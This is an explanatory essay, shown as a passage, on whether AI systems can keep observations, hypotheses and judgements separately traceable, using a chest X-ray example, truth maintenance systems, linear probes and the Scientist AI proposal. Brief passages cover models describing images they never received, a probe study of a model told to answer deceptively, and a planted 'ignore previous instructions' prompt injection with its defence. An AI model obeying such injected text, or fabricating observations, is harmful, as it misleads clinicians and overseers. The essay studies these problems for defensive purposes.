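# Whether AI systems can keep observation, hypothesis and judgement separately traceable

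## What observation, hypothesis and judgement are, and what tracing them requires

AI systems that read data and give advice produce three kinds of statement, each of which has to be checked differently. An *observation* is what the system received from outside, such as a measurement, an image, a document or the output of a software tool. A *hypothesis* is a claim about the world that the system did not receive but considers because it would explain the observations. A *judgement* is a conclusion, evaluation or decision that the system reaches from observations and hypotheses. Present-day neural networks compute all three in the same long lists of numbers, with no separate compartment for each. It is an open question whether a capable system can work this way and still let a person tell the three apart, trace each item back to its basis and check it.

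### An X-ray reading taken apart

Suppose a system reads a chest X-ray. It records an opacity in the lower lobe of the right lung, gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7, and advises treatment. The opacity is the observation. Pneumonia is the hypothesis, and 0.7 is its posterior, meaning its probability given the evidence. The advice is the judgement.

Radiologists use separate terms for what an image shows and what might have caused it. The *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (2024) defines an opacity as any nonspecific area of increased attenuation (a patch where the body has weakened the X-ray beam more than usual), and the term does not indicate its cause. Pneumonia is a diagnostic term, typically for an infection of the lung tissue. Other conditions in the glossary produce similar patches, including a partly collapsed lung, which is denser than normal lung, and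 a large collection of fluid around the lung. Such conditions could account for the remaining 0.3.

Strictly speaking, the X-ray film is what came from outside the system, and "opacity in the right lower lobe" is the system's description of it. People disagree about how much interpretation such a description already contains, but it can count as an observation as long as it describes an actual film.

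The advice to treat depends on the benefit and harm of treatment, as well as on the film and the probability of pneumonia. If B is the benefit of treating a patient who has pneumonia and H is the harm of treating one who does not, treating is better than waiting when 0.7 × B is greater than 0.3 × H, that is, when H is less than about 2.3 times B. Two hospitals can agree on the opacity and the 0.7 probability but give different advice because they assign different values to B and H. A reviewer who sees only the word "treat" cannot tell whether she disagrees with the system about the film, the probability of pneumonia, or the benefit and harm of treatment.

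"Explanation" can mean two different things in this example. The statement that pneumonia explains the opacity is a claim about the patient, and a doctor can test it with a culture or a second film. "The system advised treatment because it had registered an opacity and rated pneumonia as likely" is a claim about the system, so no test on the patient can settle it. Either claim can be true while the other is false. The patient may have pneumonia even though the advice came from the referral note, which mentioned fever and a cough. Or the system may have worked as described, but the opacity turns out to be collapsed lung. An explanation of the system's judgement is *faithful* when it names what actually caused the output.

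### Four properties that come apart

People use "traceable" loosely for at least four properties, and a system can have each of them without the next.

The kinds are *distinguishable* if one can tell from the system's state whether an item is an observation, a hypothesis or a judgement. The X-ray system has this property if it writes its statements on separate, correctly labelled lines. But the hospital took one film on Monday and another on Thursday, and the observation line doesn't show which one contains the opacity.

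An item is *traceable* if one can follow it back to the inputs and steps that produced it. With the film's number, the software version and a full log of the computation, an engineer can rerun the reading and get 0.7 again, but this does not show that the film supports 0.7. The log consists of billions of multiplications that no radiologist can assess, and if the film is in an archive closed to the reviewer, she cannot examine it either.

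The basis is *verifiable* if someone other than the system can check whether it supports the item. For example, a radiologist might get the film, find the opacity and agree that 0.7 is about right.

The system may still fail to *act on the distinction*, even when every label is correct and every link works. Suppose that before the film it held pneumonia and no pneumonia to be equally likely, and the opacity moved the odds from 1:1 to 7:3. The next morning it rereads its notes, mistakes yesterday's "pneumonia, 0.7" for a new finding, and updates on it. Counting the same evidence again multiplies the odds by another 7/3, which gives 49:9, a probability of about 0.84, although nobody has examined the patient in between.

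Conversely, a network might reliably give less weight to its own guesses even though no outsider can tell which items it treats as guesses.

### Where people already ask for the separation

US intelligence analysts work under a written rule on this point, Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes prompted Congress in 2004 to require evaluations of the analytic craft in the agencies' products. The directive codified that requirement in 2007. The version now in force is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), with technical amendments from 2022.

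Under this directive, analysts must clearly distinguish underlying intelligence information from assumptions and judgements. ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgements as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". In the X-ray case, an assumption would be that the film belongs to this patient. Analysts should state an assumption when the argument depends on it, and explain how the judgement would be affected if the assumption proved false.

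ODNI draws the lines somewhat differently from the X-ray example. It has a separate standard for rival hypotheses and groups statements of likelihood with judgements. A probability of 0.7 would be written as "likely" or "probable", the terms for 55 to 80 per cent. Analysts may not put that term in the same sentence as a confidence level, because likelihood describes the event ("pneumonia is likely") and confidence describes the basis for the judgement ("low confidence, the film is blurred"). ODNI's standards also cover both senses of explanation. Analysts must assess differing hypotheses that would explain events, and when a judgement changes, they must make clear what new information or reasoning led to the change.

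The directive also covers much more than labelling. Analysts should identify the sources and methods behind their judgements, so that the judgements can be traced. They should support those judgements with relevant information and coherent reasoning, and ODNI periodically reviews finished products, so someone other than the author checks them. Earlier judgements should not unduly constrain analysis when new developments warrant a change, which comes close to prohibiting the morning-after error in the X-ray example. The directive is not evidence that analysts comply, but it does show that a large institution wanted all four properties after a serious mistake.

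Radiology reports also separate findings from conclusions, though less strictly. The report format suggested in the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, puts the findings in the body of the report and the conclusion or diagnosis in a separate section called "impression". The impression should give a specific diagnosis when possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of possible diagnoses) when appropriate, and suggestions for follow-up. Of the six guidelines compared in *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, all but Hong Kong's recommend a similar order, with findings before differential diagnosis and conclusion. According to *The rules of actionable reporting*, the impression should synthesise what the findings mean rather than summarise them, and it is the only part that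 busy clinicians are sure to read. A reader who starts there needs a way to trace the conclusion back to the findings.

Hypothesis and judgement share one heading in that format. Breast imaging comes closer to separating them. *How to improve your breast cancer program* describes BI-RADS, a reporting system in which radiologists list findings in a fixed vocabulary, then state the degree of suspicion of cancer, then recommend what to do. *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study* describes a stricter World Health Organization scheme for research on childhood pneumonia. Readers record whether the image is good enough to interpret, then which findings are present, then a conclusion that follows from the findings by a written definition. For example, dense consolidation is enough by itself for the study's category of pneumonia. Anyone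 with the recorded findings can rederive the conclusion in seconds, so it is about as verifiable as an inference gets, but it leaves out everything else a doctor might know about the patient.

The American College of Radiology notes, in a passage on who may interpret images, that interpretations may appear anywhere in a report, including the findings. A sentence is an interpretation because of its content and the intellectual activity behind it. A line under "findings" can therefore be a hypothesis, and any label that an AI system attaches to its own output can be wrong in the same way.

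### What researchers can read inside a network

A reader can assume that a radiologist looked at a film, but cannot assume the same of an AI system. A language model draws on two sources of information. Its *context* is what it reads in its present input, here the film, the referral note and the question. Its *parametric knowledge* is what training has stored in its weights, the numbers that define the network, such as how common pneumonia is and how radiologists usually describe it. An observation of this patient can only come from the context. Parametric knowledge may derive from observations of other patients, but the system holds no document that it could provide as the source.

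Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave leading models of 2025, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without the images. Averaged over 20 categories of question, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With prompt wording that is common in evaluations, the rate rose to 90–100% for most of them. The team also trained a small text-only model on a set of chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it beat the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its answers were often right, even though none was based on observing an X-ray. The leading models' descriptions of missing images looked just like descriptions of real ones, so the text alone did not reveal that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a system's answers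 with and without the image. If the answers hardly change, they were not based on the image.

That test works from outside. To look inside, one needs a picture of how the network computes. It cuts its input into tokens, short pieces of text or image, and turns each into a list of numbers. A *layer* is one round of processing that updates all the lists, and a modern model has dozens of them. The numbers at a given layer for a given token are its *activations*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, describe the update in a standard language model as an addition:

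new list = old list + contribution from attention + contribution from the MLP

Attention mainly moves information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately and often retrieves facts stored in the network's weights. After many layers, the list is the original input plus everything the layers have added. In practice, "shared representation" means this running sum. The encodings of the patch on the film and of the suspected pneumonia are both in the same sum, and the addition itself does not label either as observation or hypothesis.

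The parts of a sum can still be separated if they point in different directions. Single numbers in the list are a poor guide to these parts because, as Barez and colleagues note, one neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human. Researchers usually look for the directions with a *linear probe*, a method that goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They collect activations from many cases with known labels and train a simple classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If it labels new cases correctly, the activations contain the labelled property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

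Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, did this for something close to the X-ray example. They asked two vision-language models radiology questions with and without the image. They labelled a with-image answer a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and genuine if the model said it could not answer without it. In pairs made up of one mirage and one genuine answer about the same image, a plain linear probe distinguished the two in 75% of cases for the smaller model and 72% for the larger, where guessing would give 50%. Probes that used the difference between the two answers in a pair reached 97% and 96%. A clinic would have only one answer, with no matched partner, so the lower figures are closer to what a probe could do in practice. The labels are also only a proxy, because a model can give the same answer with and without the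 image and still have used the image when it was available.

More generally, a probe's accuracy does not show which direction the model uses, if any, because many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). A probe can also learn the task itself instead of detecting information already in the model. One control described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) is to give each word a random label and train the same probe on those labels. In one comparison, the probe scored 97.5 on the real labels and 91.9 on the random ones, which makes the 97.5 much weaker evidence about the model than it would be alone.

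To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers make an *intervention*, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, a model from 2024, while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations at one layer into thousands of features (directions, each with a strength), subtracted chosen features, and counted how many answers flipped. Subtracting features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped up to 27% of answers. Subtracting features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and subtracting random ones flipped 1%. When the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The ordering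 therefore looks more reliable than the size of the gap, and the evidence comes from one model and one task.

Probes and interventions can give conflicting results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in one model, BAGEL, a probe on the full activations was at least 99.9% accurate at every layer, yet interventions along one or several directions had no selective effect. In another model, Chameleon-7B, the probe and intervention results agreed.

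In terms of the four properties, an accurate probe is evidence that the kinds are distinguishable, and a successful intervention is evidence that the system acts on the distinction. Neither shows which film an opacity came from or lets a radiologist judge whether the film supports 0.7. Tracing the opacity and checking the 0.7 require a link to the input and someone with access to it.

### Three positions, and what divides them

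Advocates of separate storage want the system to keep typed records, each labelled by kind and linked to whatever supports it. Advocates of a shared representation would leave everything in the model's activations and use probes and similar readouts to recover the kinds. A more sceptical position is to keep the record outside the model, with other software logging its inputs, tool calls and outputs.

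Much of the disagreement is about facts. Separate storage assumes that a system can record an observation before any hypothesis influences it, which philosophers of science have long doubted. Readout from a shared representation works only if models encode where their information came from, and it is far more useful if they also use this information about sources. An outside log can prove that the system received an X-ray, but not that the X-ray led it to recommend treatment. How serious that gap is depends on whether models can report their sources correctly and whether the reasons they state are the ones that produced their answers. If separation makes a system noticeably worse at reading X-rays, few hospitals will want it, however good its records are.

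## The case for storing them separately

Advocates of separate storage argue that when a reasoning system folds an observation into a belief, the belief doesn't show what went into it, just as a total of 12 doesn't show which numbers were added. They say that unless the system labels each item as an observation, hypothesis or judgement on entry and keeps that label, no later analysis can recover the distinction.

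### What a merged belief loses

Suppose two hospitals want to know how often a certain kind of opacity is pneumonia. Each describes its belief about that rate with a *Beta distribution*, a curve with two parameters, written Beta(a, b). The hospital's estimate of the rate is the mean of the distribution, a/(a + b). To update it, the hospital adds the number of new positive cases to a and the number of new negative cases to b. As a and b grow, each new case changes the estimate less.

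The first hospital starts from Beta(1, 1), under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. It follows ten patients, seven with pneumonia and three without, and arrives at Beta(8, 4). The second starts from Beta(7, 3), because an experienced radiologist there expects a rate of about 70%. It follows two patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and also arrives at Beta(8, 4). Both hospitals now estimate the rate at 8/12, or about 0.67, with equal confidence.

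Then the laboratory that confirmed the cases discovers a contaminated batch and withdraws all its results. The first hospital has to return its estimate to 0.5. The second has to raise its estimate to 0.7, because its two patients had lowered the radiologist's estimate. A system that stored only "Beta(8, 4)" cannot determine how much to correct the estimate, or even whether to raise or lower it. If the starting values are whole numbers of at least 1, 32 combinations of prior and data end at Beta(8, 4).

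The merged belief predicts the next patient as well as the full record does. If another positive case arrives, both hospitals' estimates move to 9/13, about 0.69, and they will keep agreeing on every later case. Merging causes problems only when someone withdraws data, doubts the radiologist or asks how much of the estimate came from patients. Storing two extra numbers avoids these problems, so merging looks like a poor choice here.

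It is less clear how far the argument applies to neural networks. A Beta distribution stores two numbers, while one layer of a network has thousands of activations. Those activations could represent the prior and the data in different directions and still support the same prediction. The arithmetic shows that merging the two can destroy the distinction between them, and that training a system only to predict does not reward preserving it. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular network has lost it.

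### Counting the same evidence twice

The X-ray system that reread its own notes counted one film twice, and other people's documents can cause the same error. If a patient is equally likely to have pneumonia or not, the odds are 1:1. A film that is four times as probable with pneumonia as without it has a *likelihood ratio* of four, and it raises the odds to 4:1, a probability of 0.80. If the radiologist then describes the film in a letter and the system files the letter as a second finding, the odds rise to 16:1, a probability of 0.94. Counting a discharge summary that quotes the letter as a third finding would raise them to 64:1, or 0.98.

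The error can change the advice. At odds of 4:1, treatment is worthwhile if its harm is less than four times its benefit, and at 16:1 the limit is sixteen times. The system would therefore wrongly recommend a drug whose harm is ten times its benefit to this patient, because it counted a photocopy as additional evidence.

The remedy is to keep apart what a belief received from different directions. Judea Pearl's *belief propagation*, a method from the 1980s for updating probabilities in a network of causes and effects, does this with two kinds of message. Predictive support, usually written π, comes down from causes. Evidential support, written λ, comes up from effects. Put pneumonia in the middle of a small network, with recent influenza as a possible cause above it and the film and a fever as effects below it. Say that the influenza history makes the odds of pneumonia 1:1, the film has a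 likelihood ratio of 4 and the fever has one of 2. The belief at the pneumonia node is the product:

belief = π × λ(film) × λ(fever) = 1 × 4 × 2 = 8, or odds of 8:1

That is a probability of 0.89. The pneumonia node also sends messages of its own, since a system may want to predict how the film will look. Here the rule is that a message to a neighbour leaves out whatever that neighbour contributed:

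message to film = π × λ(fever) = 1 × 2 = 2, or odds of 2:1

message to fever = π × λ(film) = 1 × 4 = 4, or odds of 4:1

If the pneumonia node sent its full 8:1 odds to the film node, and the film node passed them back as support, the film's evidence would be counted more than once. Pearl's rule leaves the film's own factor of 4 out of the message to the film node, so the belief stays at 8:1 however many rounds of messages the network runs. Withdrawing the film only requires replacing its factor of 4 with 1, which lowers the odds to 2:1, a probability of 0.67.

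The method gives exact answers only if there is at most one path between any two nodes. Suppose the radiologist knew about the fever when she called the film suspicious. Evidence from the fever then reaches the pneumonia node twice, once directly and once through her reading, and a network without a link from the fever to her reading will count part of that evidence twice. Separate messages prevent double counting only along recorded paths, so recording where evidence came from matters at least as much as the mathematics.

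### Truth maintenance, step by step

Researchers in artificial intelligence built systems around such records in the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that attaches a *justification* to each of its beliefs and re-evaluates its beliefs when a justification changes. The best-known version of the design appears in *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979), which also outlines how rules could guide a program's choices of what to believe, want and do.

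The clearest short description of the mechanism comes from a critic, de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*. A problem solver draws inferences, and the truth maintenance system (TMS) records them. Each statement has a node, which is either *in* (believed) or *out* (not believed). A justification names some statements that must be in and, optionally, some that must be out. A statement is in when at least one of its justifications is satisfied.

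Statements that depend on nothing else are *premises*. An *assumption*, in Doyle's sense, is a statement that is in partly because some other statement is out. "The film belongs to this patient" is one, since nobody proves it for each film and everyone relies on it until they hear of a mix-up. The X-ray case then looks like this, before and after the archive reports that it swapped two films:

| Statement | Justification | Before | After |
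|---|---|---|---|
| The film shows an opacity | Premise | in | in |
| The archive swapped the film | None at first, then the archive's report | out | in |
| The film belongs to this patient | Holds unless the archive swapped the film | in | out |
| This patient has an opacity | The film shows one, and the film is this patient's | in | out |
| This patient has pneumonia | The patient has an opacity, and no other cause is established | in | out |
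| Treatment would do more good than harm if the patient has pneumonia | Premise | in | in |
| Treat | The patient has pneumonia, and treatment would do more good than harm | in | out |

One report changes the status of five of the seven statements, and nobody has to reread the case. The program follows the links from the swapped film to whatever depends on it and leaves everything else alone. "The film shows an opacity" correctly stays in because the film does show one, although the lung is someone else's. As Doyle pointed out, the same links let a program identify the assumptions behind any belief.

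A belief marked *out* may still be true. After the swap the program has no reason to believe that the patient has pneumonia, but the patient may well have it. The TMS also requires every chain of support to end somewhere other than in itself. Suppose that a nurse copied "pneumonia" into the patient's problem list on the first day, and that the program accepts the problem list as a reason to believe in pneumonia. Without this requirement, the diagnosis and its copy could support each other indefinitely once the film is gone. The requirement also keeps the program from treating yesterday's conclusion as a new finding.

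Contradictions need more work. A second film, taken an hour after the first, shows a clear lung. The program traces both findings back to the assumptions behind them, here that each film belongs to this patient, and drops one of those assumptions. Doyle's system does this by justifying something the assumption had ruled out, for instance that the archive swapped the first film. The program records where this new hypothesis came from. Doyle called the procedure dependency-directed backtracking. It improves on undoing the latest step because it goes straight to the assumptions that contributed to the failure, and it stores the conflict so that the program does not run into it again.

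De Kleer had used such systems for reasoning about electronic circuits and found them frustrating. They hold only one consistent picture at a time, so a program cannot consider two equally plausible diagnoses at once, as a doctor does in a differential diagnosis. He also disliked that a statement's status as an assumption could change whenever its current justification changed, which is a defect for anyone who wants a statement's kind fixed on entry. For example, if a positive culture arrives and becomes the current support for "pneumonia", then "pneumonia" stops being an assumption.

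His alternative keeps a *label* on each statement, listing the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let A be the decision to assume that the first film belongs to this patient, B the same for the second film, H that nothing else caused the opacity, and C that the laboratory did not contaminate a culture that came back positive. The labels are then:

- "This patient has an opacity": {A}
- "This patient's lung is clear": {B}
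- "This patient has pneumonia": {A, H} or {C}
- "The opacity cleared within the hour": {A, B}

The two films conflict, so the program records {A, B} as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that cannot hold together. The statement that the opacity cleared within the hour loses its only support. The other statements stay because none of them depends on both A and B, and the program can keep exploring both possibilities. Someone might ask what would remain if the first film were another patient's, a question nobody could answer from Beta(8, 4). To answer it, the program looks for sets without A. Pneumonia still holds under {C}, and so does the advice to treat.

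Keeping observations separate from assumptions is useful in circuit repair. In LOCAL, a troubleshooting program that de Kleer describes, the observations are measurements and the assumptions are that individual components work correctly. The program predicts voltages and currents from those assumptions. When a prediction contradicts a measurement, the program can list the components that the prediction depended on, at least one of which must be faulty. The best next measurement is the one that gives the most information about the components the program has not yet checked.

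In terms of the four properties, a TMS makes statements distinguishable and traceable, and it acts on the distinction whenever it retracts something. It does little to verify them. The TMS treats each statement as a symbol without content, so a bad rule such as "every opacity is pneumonia" produces a wrong answer that is still traceable. Doyle later warned that his system does not maintain the consistency of beliefs "in any important sense", because it only checks that they fit the recorded justifications. A radiologist could still read the bad rule and object to it, which she could not do with a list of activations.

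There is also a philosophical case against keeping the records at all, but it looks dangerous to follow for a treatment decision. On the *foundations* view of belief, which truth maintenance follows, a rational agent holds a belief only as long as it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the *coherence* view, where a belief came from does not matter, and an agent that changes its mind should keep as many beliefs as still fit together. People seem to follow mostly the coherence view, since they remember that Canberra is the capital of Australia long after they have forgotten who told them. But when the archive reports the swap, a system that follows the coherence view could keep "pneumonia" simply because nothing contradicts it, and the patient would go on taking the drug.

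### Why learned systems overtook them

The hardest work happens outside the TMS. De Kleer puts all knowledge of the subject and all methods of inference into the problem solver. For the X-ray case, someone has to write down what counts as a reason for pneumonia, and something has to turn a film into the statement "there is an opacity". A neural network can learn from labelled examples to go from film to diagnosis, without anyone writing either part. Since those two parts account for most of the difficulty in reading an X-ray, this probably explains more of the shift to neural networks than any flaw in the TMS's record-keeping.

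Another limitation is that the statuses cannot express a probability such as 0.7. A statement is either in or out, or it holds under certain assumptions. The algorithms could also be slow. De Kleer complained that Doyle's could spend surprising effort finding a set of beliefs that satisfied all the justifications, switching some statements between in and out many times. De Kleer's own version faces up to 2ⁿ combinations of n assumptions, which is over a billion for 30 assumptions. It avoids listing them all by storing only the smallest sets that support each statement, and he said clearly that it did not suit every task.

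Researchers never entirely abandoned truth maintenance. Beck (2017) reviewed Doyle's system as a classic technique for updating conclusions step by step as new information arrives, and some designers now give AI agents memories with typed records. The older systems had no way to combine such records with a model that learns and uses probabilities.

### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose such a combination, which they call Scientist AI. Several of them, including Yoshua Bengio, work at LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal. Their main concern is safety, because a model that learns to continue human text may pick up human goals, such as self-preservation, along with human knowledge. They want a model that explains what people write without imitating it, which requires it to treat "someone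 claimed X" differently from "X".

The proposal begins before training, with a step called *epistemic contextualisation*. This step turns raw sources into records, each with exactly one of two marks. A *factual observation* is a directly measured value, the output of an executed computation, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named agent said or wrote something, together with the source, venue and time. When in doubt, the process should choose the communication act. One example in the proposal is the claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record states only that the FAQ made this claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim itself is.

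The choice of mark greatly affects the probabilities, because the system treats every record in its dataset as true. Suppose a referring doctor writes "pneumonia" for 90% of the patients who have it and 30% of those who do not. Her note has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.75. If a colleague writes "pneumonia" on every form, his note has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 0.5. If the process filed either note as a factual observation, the probability would be 1, and no later test could lower it.

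Applied strictly, the rule would also change the X-ray example. The detector's readings are measurements, but "opacity in the right lower lobe" is a radiologist's or vision model's description of them, so it would be recorded as a communication act. This moves the boundary between observation and interpretation closer to the instrument, though people have long disputed whether any record is entirely free of interpretation. The rule would also help in cases like the tests by Asadi and colleagues, where the images were missing. A model might still describe a film it never received, but the description would be recorded as that model's claim, with no detector readings to support it.

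The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although it is neither a single measurement nor a mathematical proof. They allow the designers of the process to give some scientific statements a factual meaning, but also write that the system should treat published theories as communication acts and need not accept the current consensus. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of science are settled enough to enter as facts.

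The system represents hypotheses as *latent variables*, which are statements whose truth nobody has observed and whose probability the system estimates. When someone makes a claim, the system must include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations for why they made it. Given "the doctor wrote that the patient has pneumonia", for example, it must also estimate the probability that "the patient has pneumonia" is true. Bengio and colleagues expect latent variables to explain much of what people say, because one fact about the world can account for many people's statements about it, while a model with only statements has to account for each one separately.

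Observations and latent variables share the same wording, called factual syntax. "The patient has pneumonia" reads the same whether a record establishes it or the system is only considering it. It counts as an observation if it is in the dataset and as a hypothesis otherwise. The marks therefore distinguish claims from factual statements, but telling observations from hypotheses also requires the dataset.

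Two learned components work with these statements. The *Predictor* receives a question y and a context x and returns a probability, written Q(y | x). Its training target is the posterior that a Bayesian reasoner would reach from a broad prior and the whole dataset. The *Explainer* suggests latent statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are. The system then averages over the possibilities. Suppose the question is whether the patient's fever will fall within three days on antibiotics, and the Explainer suggests pneumonia. If the Predictor gives pneumonia 0.7, and gives the fever a 0.8 chance of falling with pneumonia and 0.2 without it, the answer is:

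0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The system can return the latent statements along with the 0.62 as an explanation. A doctor who thinks pneumonia is no more likely than not can enter 0.5 for pneumonia and get 0.50 instead of 0.62. An earlier version of the proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes such explanations as sparse causal models that link observed and latent statements in a form people can read.

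Judgements belong to a third component, the *scaffold*, which is ordinary program code that calls the Predictor and determines what to do with the answer, using criteria that people have written down and audited. In the X-ray case, the scaffold would hold the values for the benefit and harm of treatment, where a reviewer could find them. The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold.

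The design also addresses the morning-after error. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, and any newly imported document must first be contextualised, so yesterday's "pneumonia, 0.7" would come back as something the system said yesterday. Bengio and colleagues also model the system's released predictions as interventions, meaning actions that can have effects but are not evidence about their own causes. A prediction may change what the doctors do next, but it gives no new reason to think that the patient had pneumonia.

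### When the label is wrong

Every later step depends on the component that assigns the marks, which does not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues say they specify contextualisation only as a set of requirements and provide no completed algorithm. The obvious objection is that this component will make mistakes, and that a wrong mark is worse than none because later steps rely on it.

They accept that contextualisation may introduce rare errors, but argue that data-quality checks should flag suspicious observations, and that in safety-critical uses the system should respond to such uncertainty by widening its probabilities or declining to answer. Defaulting to communication acts also helps, because misfiling a claim as a measurement is much worse than the reverse. The system then treats the claim as certain, whereas a measurement misfiled as a claim only loses some of its force, and other evidence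 can make up for that.

The reply is sensible but incomplete. If the process misfiled one record in 10,000 in a dataset of a billion, it would create 100,000 false certainties or needlessly weakened measurements. Declining to answer works only if something signals that a record is doubtful. The marks cannot do this, since each record has exactly one of the two and neither expresses doubt. Doubtful records would therefore have to be caught by the quality checks, which the proposal mentions but does not describe. A third mark for uncertain cases, or a probability attached to each mark, would be a natural addition, but a record's kind would then no longer be simply fixed on entry.

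Deliberate attacks are harder still to handle. If someone plants the sentence "ignore previous instructions" in a document, the system should record that the document contains this sentence, and has no reason to obey it. Likewise, it should treat a planted falsehood as evidence that a source made the claim, and weigh the possibility that the claim is true against other explanations for why the source made it. Bengio and colleagues consider this partial protection and do not rule out attacks that systematically affect the contextualising component. An attacker who could make that component accept claims as measurements could choose what the system treats as certain.

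The case for Scientist AI is so far theoretical. The 2026 paper contains definitions, proofs and arguments but no experiments, and it lists testing contextualisation as future work. It suggests asking a trained Predictor about the same thing as a fact and as a claim, for example "compound C is toxic" and "someone stated that compound C is toxic", to see whether it distinguishes the two in subjects where its training data consisted almost entirely of claims. It also suggests checking whether the answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation. Thirteen days after the paper's date, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, and described them as essential to training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale.

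Even if such tests succeed, the separation may not extend into the network. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn one representation for both a claim and the fact it asserts, because the same words name both and sharing a representation compresses the data most efficiently. The marks apply to the Predictor's inputs and to the questions people ask it, but its activations mix everything, as in any other network. They also concede that the Predictor could hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, which would never appear in an explanation.

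## The case for one shared representation

Advocates of a shared representation see a network's mixing of observation, hypothesis and judgement as a strength. They argue that a system interprets evidence well only if its expectations can guide how it reads the data and the data can correct its expectations, as arguably happens in human perception. A system that settles its observations before it reasons loses some of this two-way influence.

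Suppose a patient has three X-ray views, and each shows a faint patch in the same place. Each patch is 1.5 times as probable with pneumonia as without it, and the initial probability of pneumonia is 0.5. A system that must write down its observations before forming hypotheses has to decide, view by view, whether to record a patch. If it records a patch only when that ratio is at least 2, it records nothing, and the probability stays at 0.5. If the three views are independent evidence, a system that uses all three patches multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times, which raises them from 1:1 to about 3.4:1, a probability of 0.77.

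Advocates of separate storage could propose recording the likelihood ratio, 1.5, instead of "no opacity". But a likelihood ratio compares particular hypotheses, so the ratio for pneumonia doesn't help when a doctor later suspects a broken rib. Keeping the film and rereading it for each new hypothesis seems a better answer, although each rereading then happens inside a network that mixes the film with the hypothesis.

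The case also rests on the claim that mixing observation, hypothesis and judgement in one representation need not erase any information. A neural network layer holds thousands of numbers, compared with two for a Beta distribution, so it has room to store both content and its source.

### Two directions in one vector

Many methods for reading activations rely on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model stores each concept as a direction, and that the further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more of the concept is present. Henry (2026) explains the hypothesis for general readers in *Three Ideas and a Black Box*. To find the direction for credibility, he writes pairs of passages that differ in credibility, runs them through a model, and subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other.

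Let c be the direction for some content, say "opacity", and s the direction for its source, where 1 means that the system received the item and 0 means that it guessed. Both directions have length 1. A vector with content 2 and source 1 is then:

x = 2c + 1s

To read the source, one takes a weighted sum of x, as a linear probe does, with the numbers in s as the weights. If c and s are at right angles, the content contributes nothing:

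source reading = 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

The same calculation with c gives exactly 2, so one list of numbers holds both items and neither disturbs the other. Now suppose the directions lean towards each other, with a cosine of 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees):

source reading = 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 1 = 1.6

The content reading also rises, to 2.3.

These errors would make the guesses that the model represents most strongly look most like observations, and those are the guesses a reviewer most needs to catch. A guess with content 2 has a true source value of 0 but reads as 0.6, so a cut-off halfway between 0 and 1 would classify it as an observation. A guess with content 4 reads as 1.2, which is higher than the 1.15 of a faint observation with content 0.5.

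Someone who knows both directions can correct for the overlap. Subtracting 0.3 times the content reading from the source reading gives 1.6 − 0.69 = 0.91, which does not change with the strength of the content. A linear probe can learn this correction from examples in which content and source vary independently, but not if every strong example in its training data came from a real film. On the standard account, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models have anything like the direction s.

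### Which claim was observed?

Even perfectly separate directions are not enough once there are two claims. Let A be "there is an opacity" and B "there is fluid around the lung", and suppose the system observed A and guessed B. If it adds one feature for each claim and one for each kind, it gets:

A + B + observed + guessed

If it had observed B and guessed A, it would get:

B + A + observed + guessed

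The two sums are the same vector. Four probes, one for each feature, would be perfectly accurate in both cases but wouldn't show which claim is based on a film. Researchers call this the *binding problem*.

One remedy is to keep the claims at separate tokens. In *transformers*, the networks behind most current language models, the list at the word "opacity" can hold A + observed, and the list at "fluid" can hold B + guessed. A reader who checks each list separately gets the pairs right. The difficulty returns when the model draws its conclusion, because attention may add information from both words together at one later token. The earlier lists still exist, but the reader has to find out which ones contributed to the conclusion.

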